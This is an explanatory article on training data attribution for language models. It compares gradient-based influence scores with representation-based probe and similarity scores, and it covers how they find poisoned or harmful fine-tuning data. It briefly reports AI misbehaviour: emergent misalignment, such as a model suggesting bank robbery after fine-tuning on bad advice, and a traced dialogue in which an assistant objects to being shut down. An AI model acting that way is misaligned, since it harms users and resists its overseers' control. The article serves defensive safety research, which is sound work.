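# Gradient-based and representation-based training data attribution: cost, robustness, and when the cheaper scores suffice

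## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Developers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose what to train on and, in AI safety, to find the examples that led a model to behave harmfully. Gradient-based methods compute how each example would change the model's weights. Representation-based methods, which run much faster, compare the model's internal activations on each example with its activations on a harmful test case or with a representation of a harmful trait. Whether the faster methods find the right examples seems to depend a good deal on the data.

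Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on ten thousand conversations from several sources. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to explain how to forge a prescription, but now it explains this about one time in five. Some of the conversations are presumably responsible. Reading them all would be slow and might not identify which ones, since a harmless-looking conversation can still weaken the model's refusals. The company needs to rank the conversations by how much they contributed to the change, so that someone can inspect or delete the top few hundred.

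In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire took 120 prompts from a public chat log, drew 100 responses to each from OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, and had another model grade them. The share of harmful responses rose sharply from one stage of OLMo's training to the next, but only on prompts that contained a distractor. Ai2, the research institute that develops OLMo, publishes the individual responses it trains on, which lets outsiders look for the examples that caused such a change.

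### What training does to a model

A language model consists of numbers called weights, arranged in layers that process text one after another. Training adjusts the weights. For each example, the training software computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it should have produced. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves each weight slightly against its gradient, which makes the example's words more probable.

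Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually to give it a certain style or skill. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with an answer to imitate. Many experiments on harmful data use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that takes less compute. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed. For each weight matrix, it trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added as a correction. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed what the small matrices can hold. This gives some reason to expect results from LoRA runs to carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, at least for datasets of that size.

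*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a simple form of preference training in which each example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Two answers that both look innocent can therefore teach something bad through the difference between them.

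While the model processes a text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for each word or piece of a word. These numbers are called activations, or the hidden state. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have similarity 1, while (1, 2) and (−2, 1) have similarity 0.

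A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for harmfulness, researchers collect activations from texts labelled harmful or harmless, then fit one coefficient for each number in the activation vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The coefficients also form a vector, and fitting them is one way to find a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space that represents harmfulness or whatever else the labels marked.

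### The counterfactual behind the rankings

Tracing a model's behaviour to a training example means asking how the model would have behaved had it been trained without that example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames the question this way for single examples. *GUDA* (2026), which concerns image generators, frames it for whole groups, comparing the full model with one trained without the group. The influence of an example on a behaviour is the difference in that behaviour between models trained with and without it, averaged over the random choices that vary between training runs, such as the order of the data.

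In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the definition is incomplete until one specifies how to measure the behaviour, what change to make to the example, and what training process follows the change. The change could be deleting the example or giving it slightly more weight, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) starts from adding a second copy. Li and colleagues tested whether such choices affect how examples rank, using an image classifier simple enough that they could compute the answers accurately. Deleting examples gave a different ranking from upweighting them, and the ranking after a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for a model that reaches its new optimum. So two methods can disagree about which examples matter and both be right.

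The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to delete it, train again and compare. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 examples on GPT2-small, a tiny model by present standards, with a training set of 1,024 text sequences. Repeating the procedure with 50 random seeds, to average out chance differences between runs, brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that Dolci, the preference dataset behind the OLMo models, has about 260,000 pairs. Testing every pair this way would take about 13 million runs, on a model dozens of times larger.

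Measuring the effect of deleting each example alone doesn't capture the effect of deleting several together. If a dataset contains the same harmful conversation twice, both copies may get a low score because deleting either one changes little, even if deleting both would change a lot. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that scoring examples one at a time and taking the highest-scoring ones ignores interactions between them. Most methods do this anyway, because the same scores can be used to choose any number of examples to delete.

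### Two ways to avoid retraining

Gradient-based methods use the trained model's gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. For a behaviour of interest, such as a harmful answer to a test prompt, they compute which change in the weights would make that answer more likely. They then compute the change that each training example produces, and give the example a high score if the two changes point the same way. The best-known version, the influence function, also corrects for the curvature of the loss, because the same push can move some weights much further than others. The advantage of these methods is that they approximate a stated counterfactual. However, they require a gradient for every training example, with one entry per trained weight, and the approximation can be poor in deep networks.

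Representation-based scores compare a training example's activations at some layer of the model with a reference, without using the weights directly. The reference can be the activation on a test case, with cosine similarity as the score (RepSim). It can also be a concept direction for a trait such as "evil", with the score measuring how far the example's activation lies along it, as in Vector Filter and Projection Difference. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) notes that these projection scores need only the original model, so a developer can score the data before training on them. But no step involves a model trained on different data. A high score means that the example resembles the behaviour in the model's activations, and only experiments can establish whether such examples also tend to influence the behaviour.

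### How to test a ranking

A planted-data test starts from examples already known to be harmful. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats and checked how well each method's ranking picked out the unsafe ones. The test needs no retraining and has a clear right answer, but that answer is a label, which is only a proxy for influence. In datasets where half the examples were flawed, Kowal and colleagues observed that some flawed examples produce worse models than others, a difference that a yes-or-no label cannot express.

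A method can also pass a planted-data test without attributing anything. Planted examples tend to look different from the chats around them, so a toxicity classifier can find them without any information about the training run. Jiao and colleagues found that such classifiers matched or beat the attribution methods in some of the applications they tried. When they added safe look-alikes to the clean data, such as toxic prompts followed by refusals, the attribution methods did substantially worse.

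A remove-and-retrain test comes closer to what the company with the forged prescriptions wants. It involves deleting the top-ranked tenth of the data, retraining the model, and checking whether the harmful answers become rarer. Kowal and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-ranked examples, which ought to make the model worse. A drop in harmful answers after deletion is causal evidence about the deleted group, provided that someone has also tried deleting the same number of examples at random. This control matters because in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, deletions guided by several attribution methods often did worse than random ones.

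Failures of this test are hard to interpret. If a dataset contains 2,000 harmful examples and the test removes the worst 500, the other 1,500 may be enough to sustain the behaviour, even if the ranking was perfect. Even when the test succeeds, it doesn't show which of the deleted examples mattered.

The linear datamodeling score, defined by Park, Georgiev and colleagues in *TRAK* (2023), tests attribution scores over the whole dataset. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half the total, and train a model on each. For every subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict how strongly the model trained on it will show the behaviour. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the subsets' ranking by prediction and their ranking by measured behaviour. A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in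 exactly the right order, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, with repeated training runs on each.

This test uses no labels, and a method can't do well by spotting toxic words unless those words predict what the retrained models do. The test is hard to do well on. On the image and text classifiers that Park and colleagues tried, similarity of representations gave no meaningful predictions, and the influence functions of the time also did poorly.

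The datamodeling score has weaknesses of its own. It takes hundreds of training runs, which keeps it to small models. Chance variation between runs also lowers the result for even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that on a small image classifier this noise had about 3.4 times the variance that came from the choice of subset. By their formula, averaging five runs per subset would still leave the correlation about 23 per cent too low. (On their two language tasks the noise was far smaller, and the same formula gives a shortfall of a few per cent.)

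Adding up scores also assumes that examples do not interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a case where a predictor's direct forecasts correlated at 0.74 with the retraining outcomes, while sums of individual scores from the same predictor correlated at only 0.39. Another difficulty is that random subsets differ little in how much rare harmful data they contain, which is the difference the developer cares about. If 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, a random half will contain about 50 of them, give or take five.

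### Reading the numbers

Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked examples that are harmful. If 40 of the top 50 are harmful, precision at 50 is 0.8. A random ranking would score about 0.01 on average when 100 harmful examples are mixed with 10,000 others, but 0.5 when half the data are harmful, so 0.8 is a much smaller achievement in the second case.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two harmful examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. When harmful data are rare, ROC-AUC can make a method look better than it is. If a ranking has 500 harmless examples at the top, then 100 harmful ones, then 9,500 more harmless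 ones, its ROC-AUC is 0.95, but a developer who reads the first 500 entries finds no harmful ones.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, so it measures the model rather than the ranking. A model that complies with 30 of 200 harmful requests has a rate of 15 per cent. If it complies with only 12 after training data is deleted and the model is retrained, the rate falls to 6 per cent. Goodfire's harmful response rate for OLMo is the same kind of measure. Such rates depend on which requests are used and on the grader, which is often another language model.

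### Emergent misalignment and "out of distribution"

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning a model on bad car maintenance advice. The model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven, with some questions drawing far more harm than others.

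Attribution is hard in such cases because the responsible example and the harmful answer may share no vocabulary, topic or format. Researchers call this situation "out of distribution", but they also use the phrase for a different problem.

A domain gap is a difference in subject and form between the training data and the prompts that reveal the behaviour. For example, the training data may be Python functions while the prompts are questions about money or boredom. This gap exists whichever method one uses. A second problem affects only probes and concept directions. Researchers may build them from data that differs from the data to be scored. A probe fitted to cruel and kind chat replies may give meaningless values on Python functions, because the data used to fit it contained no code.

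Either problem can occur alone. A probe fitted to secure and insecure code can score more code like the examples it was fitted to, even if the harm shows up in chat. A probe fitted to English chats may misjudge Korean ones, even if the harmful answers are also in Korean. Both problems are present when a researcher derives an "evil" direction from conversations and uses it to rank a dataset of insecure code, and the researcher can't tell from a bad ranking alone which problem caused it.

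## How do gradient-based scores work?

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The function takes only a few steps to derive, and most other gradient-based scores approximate or drop part of it.

### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on training example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. In the ideal case, training finds the weights θ* that minimise J. If z is given a little extra weight ε, training instead minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the optimum moves to a new point θ(ε). The influence function measures how fast the optimum moves with ε.

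At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives:

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves around θ*. Solving for the movement of the weights gives:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last step goes from weights to behaviour. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a harmful answer to a test prompt. By the chain rule:

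df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying this by 1/N estimates the effect of adding a second copy of z, and multiplying by −1/N estimates the effect of deleting it.

The sign is easy to get wrong. If f is the loss on a harmful answer, a negative result means that extra weight on z lowers this loss, which makes the harmful answer more likely. Dropping the minus sign gives the responsible examples high scores instead. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gets the same result by taking f to be the log-probability of the answer. Either way, the score is the gradient of the test loss, times H⁻¹, times the gradient of the training loss.

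The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight that estimates the average of 2, 4 and 9, where the loss is half the squared distance. The optimum is 5, the curvature is 1, and the gradient for the number 9 is −4. The formula predicts that deleting the 9 will lower the estimate by 4/3, but the true drop is 2. This error arises because the formula divides by N instead of N − 1, so with a thousand numbers it would be 0.1%.

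The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that this minimum is unique, so that H has an inverse, and that the change is small. The first two assumptions usually fail for language models. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, when some curvatures can still be negative. Many settings of the weights also fit the data equally well, which leaves directions with no curvature. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) shows that using the raw Hessian anyway can give unstable results. On a model that handles images and text, the ten most influential examples found after 160 solver iterations included none of the ten found after 10 iterations.

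### What the curvature correction does

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so H = diag(10, 0.1). The test gradient is (1, 1), training example A has gradient (2, 0), and training example B has gradient (0, 0.5). A plain dot product with the test gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5. The influence function first divides each component of the training gradient by the curvature in that weight, so A scores 2/10 = 0.2 and B scores 0.5/0.1 = 5, which ranks B first.

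The difference comes from the rest of the training data. A has a large gradient on the first weight, but the average loss rises steeply as that weight moves, so counting A more heavily in training shifts the optimum only slightly. B has a smaller gradient, but it falls on a weight that the other examples barely constrain, so the optimum moves a long way. In a language model, the steep directions are roughly those that change the predictions on much of the training data. A plain dot product can therefore overrate examples that share only very common features with the test answer, such as its format.

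### Approximations for large models

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. But one can multiply the inverse of H by the test gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. An iterative method called LiSSA approximates the result of that multiplication without writing H down, but Grosse and colleagues note that it often needs thousands of iterations, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient.

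Nearly all practical versions use damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) follows Grosse and colleagues in setting λ to a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-weight example, λ would be about 0.5, and the scores would be 0.19 for A and 0.83 for B. B would still rank first, but its score would be about 4 times A's instead of 25 times. With λ above 3.2, A would rank first again, because heavy damping makes the influence function behave like a plain dot product.

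Damping also changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues combine it with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for H that has no negative curvatures. The resulting formula makes sense even if the model hasn't converged. It estimates how the weights would move from their current values if one lowered the loss on z while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's outputs on the training data. This is a more local change than retraining would produce. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this local change, and they expect such scores to miss large reorganisations of the network during training.

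Their main contribution was to apply EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to language models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC builds on an older method, K-FAC, which handles each layer separately and ignores curvature between layers. At each token (a word or piece of a word), a layer's gradient is the product of its input activations and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's curvature matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means storing 34 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴. EK-FAC measures the actual curvature along each of the axes that K-FAC finds, but it can't correct the axes themselves if they point the wrong way.

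In one test, Grosse and colleagues traced a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the largest model, the top training passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning.

DataInf estimates curvature from the training gradients, as the average over examples of each gradient's outer product with itself. Computing the damped inverse of this average takes a lot of computation, but the damped inverse for a single example has a simple formula, so Kwon and colleagues invert first and average afterwards. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but the result differs from the inverse of the average. Suppose that, for one weight, half the examples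 have a squared gradient of 20 and the other half have 0, with damping λ = 1. The correct inverse is 1/11, or 0.09, but DataInf averages 1/21 and 1, which gives 0.52. Kwon and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, and recommend the method for LoRA, where the trained layers are small.

TracIn has no curvature correction. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single training step on z. A step of size η moves the weights against z's gradient, so it changes the test loss by about −η times the dot product of z's gradient and the gradient of the test loss. A positive dot product means the step made the test answer more likely. z's score is the sum of these products over all the steps that used it. In practice TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints instead of every step,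 which may make it less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. TracIn also counts only the immediate effect of each step. If later examples move the weights back, z's score stays the same, whereas the influence function would account for this through H⁻¹.

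*LESS* (2024) adapts TracIn to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are, so the step points in a different direction from the gradient. This division works like a partial curvature correction, since weights with high curvature tend to have large gradients. LESS computes the Adam step for each training example and takes its cosine similarity with the test gradient. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), it then adds up the similarities over several checkpoints, counting checkpoints with higher learning rates more heavily.

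Many of these methods also compress the gradients, because storing or recomputing one for every training example is a separate bottleneck (*LoRIF*).

### Why short responses get high scores

In instruction tuning, the loss on a response is usually the average over its tokens, so its gradient is an average of token gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel out. If the token gradients were unrelated and equally long, the average over T tokens would be 1/√T times as long as a single token's gradient. A four-token response would then have a gradient five times as long as that of a 100-token response, and its dot-product score would be five times as high for the same alignment with the test gradient.

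*LESS* reports that gradients get much shorter as responses get longer. When the method used dot products instead of cosine similarity, it picked much shorter responses, and models trained on them did markedly worse, sometimes worse than models trained on randomly chosen data. Summing the loss over tokens, as Grosse and colleagues do, should favour long examples instead, because under the same assumption the summed gradient grows with √T.

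Cosine similarity solves this by dividing by the gradients' lengths, which also keeps a few examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every test case. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that ordinary influence functions often returned atypical, high-loss images, while cosine similarity returned images that resembled the test case. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides EK-FAC scores by the length of the training gradient for a similar reason.

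But normalising can overcorrect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) examined the Wikipedia sentences that ranked highest for factual statements. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

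Normalising also discards real differences in the size of an effect. In the two-weight example, A and B both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the test gradient, so they tie. LESS would also tie them, because Adam's division changes the lengths of these two gradients but not their directions. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this by dividing both the test gradient and the training gradient by the square root of the curvature before comparing them. A then scores 0.10 and B scores 0.995.

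### Does the curvature matter in practice?

If the damped inverse were close to a multiple of the identity matrix, it would scale all directions equally and leave the ranking unchanged. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens in language models. In their tests, RepSim identified the relevant training examples more reliably than influence functions did, and LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of plain dot products. They offer a theorem to explain the LiSSA result: if H has low rank, meaning that most directions have no curvature, then (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature.

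The theorem fails in the directions where curvature matters. With a curvature of 10 and λ = 0.1, the true inverse is about 0.1, while 1/λ is 10. The theorem's estimate of the error is 1,000, about a hundred times the actual error. The proof expands the inverse as a series in H/λ, which converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ. But Li and colleagues use the same damping rule as Grosse and colleagues, which sets λ to a tenth of the average curvature, so the largest curvature must be at least ten times λ.

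A low-rank curvature matrix does not justify approximating its damped inverse by I/λ. The approximation is exact in directions without curvature, which may be the vast majority. But if the curvature is estimated from the training gradients, as in DataInf, those gradients have no component in the flat directions. The scores therefore depend entirely on the directions where the approximation is wrong.

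The results more likely match because the methods Li and colleagues tested apply little curvature correction. The team ran LiSSA for ten rounds. Starting from the test gradient, ten rounds can stretch the flattest direction at most 11 times as much as the steepest, even if the correct ratio is in the thousands. DataInf is similarly limited because its inverse equals I/λ minus a correction that shrinks a layer's directions by fractions adding up to less than 1. It can therefore shrink at most one direction by 90 per cent, whereas under the usual damping rule the exact inverse shrinks even a direction of average curvature by 91 per cent.

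*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* estimated curvature for about 600 million weights from only 32 examples. The correction barely changed the test gradient, which had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the original. The usual numerical checks didn't reveal the problem, and the rankings were highly stable across different sets of 32 examples. Stable rankings therefore don't show that the curvature estimate has any effect. The study switched to EK-FAC.

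Other experiments suggest that curvature does matter. Kwon and colleagues computed exact damped influence functions for RoBERTa-large, a relatively small language model, and found that DataInf tracked them significantly better than plain dot products did. This is evidence that DataInf better approximates the influence formula, but not that it better predicts the effects of retraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the data. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, they measured what share of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The best scores reached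 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30 per cent for reflexives like "himself", where a keyword search got 100 per cent.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) give the most careful comparison of curvature estimates. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, which let them compute the exact Hessian and retrain about 5,000 times per setting. Better curvature estimates consistently gave higher linear datamodeling scores. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by a version that ignores curvature between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The gaps widened in deeper networks and narrowed as training converged.

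Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification contributed to the loss of accuracy. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix added under 4 per cent of the error in the curvature but caused 72 per cent of the drop in the datamodeling score. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5 per cent of the drop, while ignoring curvature between layers caused 47 per cent and going from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused 39 per cent. However, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC over K-FAC in their language models, so the detailed results from digit classifiers may not apply to language models. Hong and colleagues' ranking also includes only curvature estimates, not a plain dot product.

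However, some evidence suggests that correcting for curvature isn't always worthwhile. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work in which scores without curvature ranked examples much like true influence did in many practical settings. The cited work also found that errors in the estimated inverse of the curvature matrix could make a corrected score worse than an uncorrected one. Sindlinger and colleagues mention that plain gradient similarity often matches EK-FAC in fine-tuning, which is the setting of most work on harmful data. A good curvature estimate probably helps, but for fine-tuning it isn't clear that the improvement justifies the extra computation.

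### Convergence and the size of weight changes

Li and colleagues have two other objections, which don't depend on their theorem. The first is that influence functions assume a converged model, but it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. When they computed scores across successive checkpoints, the accuracy of DataInf and of plain dot products was unstable, rising and falling together, while RepSim stayed accurate throughout.

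The local reinterpretation by Grosse and colleagues partly addresses this by giving the score a meaning at any checkpoint. But a well-defined score can still poorly predict the effect of retraining, and the reinterpretation doesn't explain why accuracy was so unstable. Averaging over checkpoints, as TracIn and LESS do, should at least make a ranking depend less on where training stopped.

The second objection is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open chat model, separately on harmless and harmful data. Both versions ended up at a distance of 0.13 from the original model, but the attack success rate changed by 0.24 percentage points for the harmless version and by about 91 for the harmful one.

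However, these distances ignore direction, which the influence function accounts for by multiplying the weight change by the test gradient. With a test gradient of (1, 1), a small step along (1, 1) changes the test loss, while an equally long step along (1, −1) leaves it almost unchanged. In the study, the harmless and harmful models probably moved in very different directions, since they ended up 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if they had moved at right angles to each other.

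Part of the objection still holds. The models trained on harmful and on mixed data behaved almost identically, yet they were 0.16 apart, so their weights had also moved in very different directions. Most of the change in the weights evidently had nothing to do with harmfulness, and a gradient-based score has to pick out the small part that did. It does this by extrapolating linearly from tiny changes in the loss. A model that goes from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying with nine in ten may have changed too much for that to work.

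## How do probe and projection scores work, and why should they track influence?

Representation-based scores avoid this extrapolation because they don't estimate changes in the weights. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, write that these scores instead assume an example is influential if it lies close to the test case in some feature space. That assumption needs justification, since a text can resemble a harmful answer and still teach the model nothing new. The formula for a single layer's gradient provides part of the justification, because it includes the similarity of activations as a factor. Kowal and colleagues offer another justification for projection scores by deriving them from the influence function through a series of approximations.

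### Building a concept direction

The usual way to build a concept direction is to compare responses that differ in one trait and in as little else as possible. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the standard recipe for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied a version of it to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. They had another language model write 50 moral dilemmas, then collected answers to each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less. They then ran each answer through Qwen and averaged the activations over its tokens. The concept direction at a given layer is the mean difference:

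v = average over pairs of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the averaged activation for the altruistic answer and a⁻ is the one for its counterpart. Sun and Zhang used the direction from layer 20.

To check that this direction affects behaviour, they added three times v to Qwen's activations while it played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away. This raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Subtracting v had weaker effects, and large subtractions raised the offers in two games. Answers under selfish instructions also had about the same projections as answers under no instruction. A low projection may therefore mean only that the trait is absent, so the examples ranked lowest for "evil" are not necessarily especially kind.

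A direction can also capture how a response sounds. When Sun and Zhang added a direction for forgiveness, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but Qwen's choices in several games became less forgiving. A training example that merely sounds harsh might likewise lie far along an "evil" direction.

The other common method uses the coefficients of a linear probe. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers usually fit these probes with logistic regression or a support vector machine, both of which find a flat boundary between activations with and without the concept. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, such a boundary nearly always exists, even for random labels, so it is important to test a probe on held-out examples.

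The difference of means and a least-squares probe generally give different directions. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the difference of means describes how activations move when the concept changes, while the probe gives the best linear estimate of the concept from the activations. If Δ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the probe's direction is Σ⁻¹Δ.

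Suppose harmful texts average (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), and the second coordinate measures informality. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the probe's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). An informal, harmless text at (0.8, 1) has a projection of 0.8 on the difference of means and 0 on the probe's direction. The probe's weight on informality is negative because informality accompanies high values of the first coordinate without indicating harm. This correction depends on correlations in the probe's training data, which may not hold in the texts to be scored.

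### The scores

RepSim compares a training example z with a test case:

RepSim(z) = cos(h(z), h(z_test))

Li and colleagues took h to be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the text. Schoenegger and Roth also tried averaging the final layer over all tokens. The choice of layer can matter. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that in two families of open models, the cosine similarities between token activations varied little in the middle layers, which makes examples hard to tell apart there, and varied more again near the last layer. The similarity measure seems to matter less. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports similar performance with cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

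Some researchers don't treat high similarity as evidence of influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses similarity scores to retrieve the training data that a model represents as similar to its output, and explicitly makes no claim about what caused the output.

Vector Filter and Projection Difference use a concept direction instead of a test case. For a training example with prompt x and response y, let a(x, y) be the activation at a chosen layer, usually averaged over the response. Let y′ be the response that the model itself gives to x before fine-tuning. Then:

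Vector Filter(z) = v · a(x, y)

Projection Difference(z) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A Vector Filter score of zero has no particular meaning. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) built an "evil" direction for a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and projected the model's activations on malicious training texts onto it. The average projection was −22.9, and it rose by 5.7 after training on such texts, as expected. Only differences between projections are informative, so a negative Vector Filter score doesn't mean that an example is safe.

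### What similarity leaves out

K-FAC relies on the fact that a linear layer's gradient at one token combines its input activation h with the gradient δ at its output, also called the error signal. For the weight in row i and column j, the gradient is δᵢhⱼ. To take the dot product of two such gradients, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum splits into two factors:

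∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = (δ · δ′) × (h · h′)

This identity holds for one token from each text. For whole texts, one adds up the products over all pairs of tokens. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to build small models that preserve the influence scores of large ones. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) use it to compute gradient dot products without storing the gradients.

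The final hidden state is the input to the model's output layer, so RepSim roughly measures the second factor, the similarity of inputs. It leaves out the error signals, which contain the information about what the model should have predicted.

Suppose two training examples share the prompt "How do I forge a prescription?", but one response begins with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry". At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the same text in both cases, so the hidden states are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. At the output layer, the error signal for each word is its predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the correct word. If the model gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 each, the error signals are (−0.5, 0.5) for the compliant example and (0.5, −0.5) for the refusal. Their dot product is −0.5, and the gradients point in opposite directions. Training on the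 compliant example therefore makes compliance more likely and training on the refusal makes it less likely, but a score based on hidden-state similarity at this position cannot distinguish them.

The opposition is weaker when the model spreads its probability over many words. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the dot product is negative when the probability is spread evenly over M words that include both answers. The cosine similarity of the gradients is then −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two words and about −0.01 for a hundred. A safety-trained model given a harmful request is probably closer to the two-word case, since most of its probability goes to a few ways of complying or refusing.

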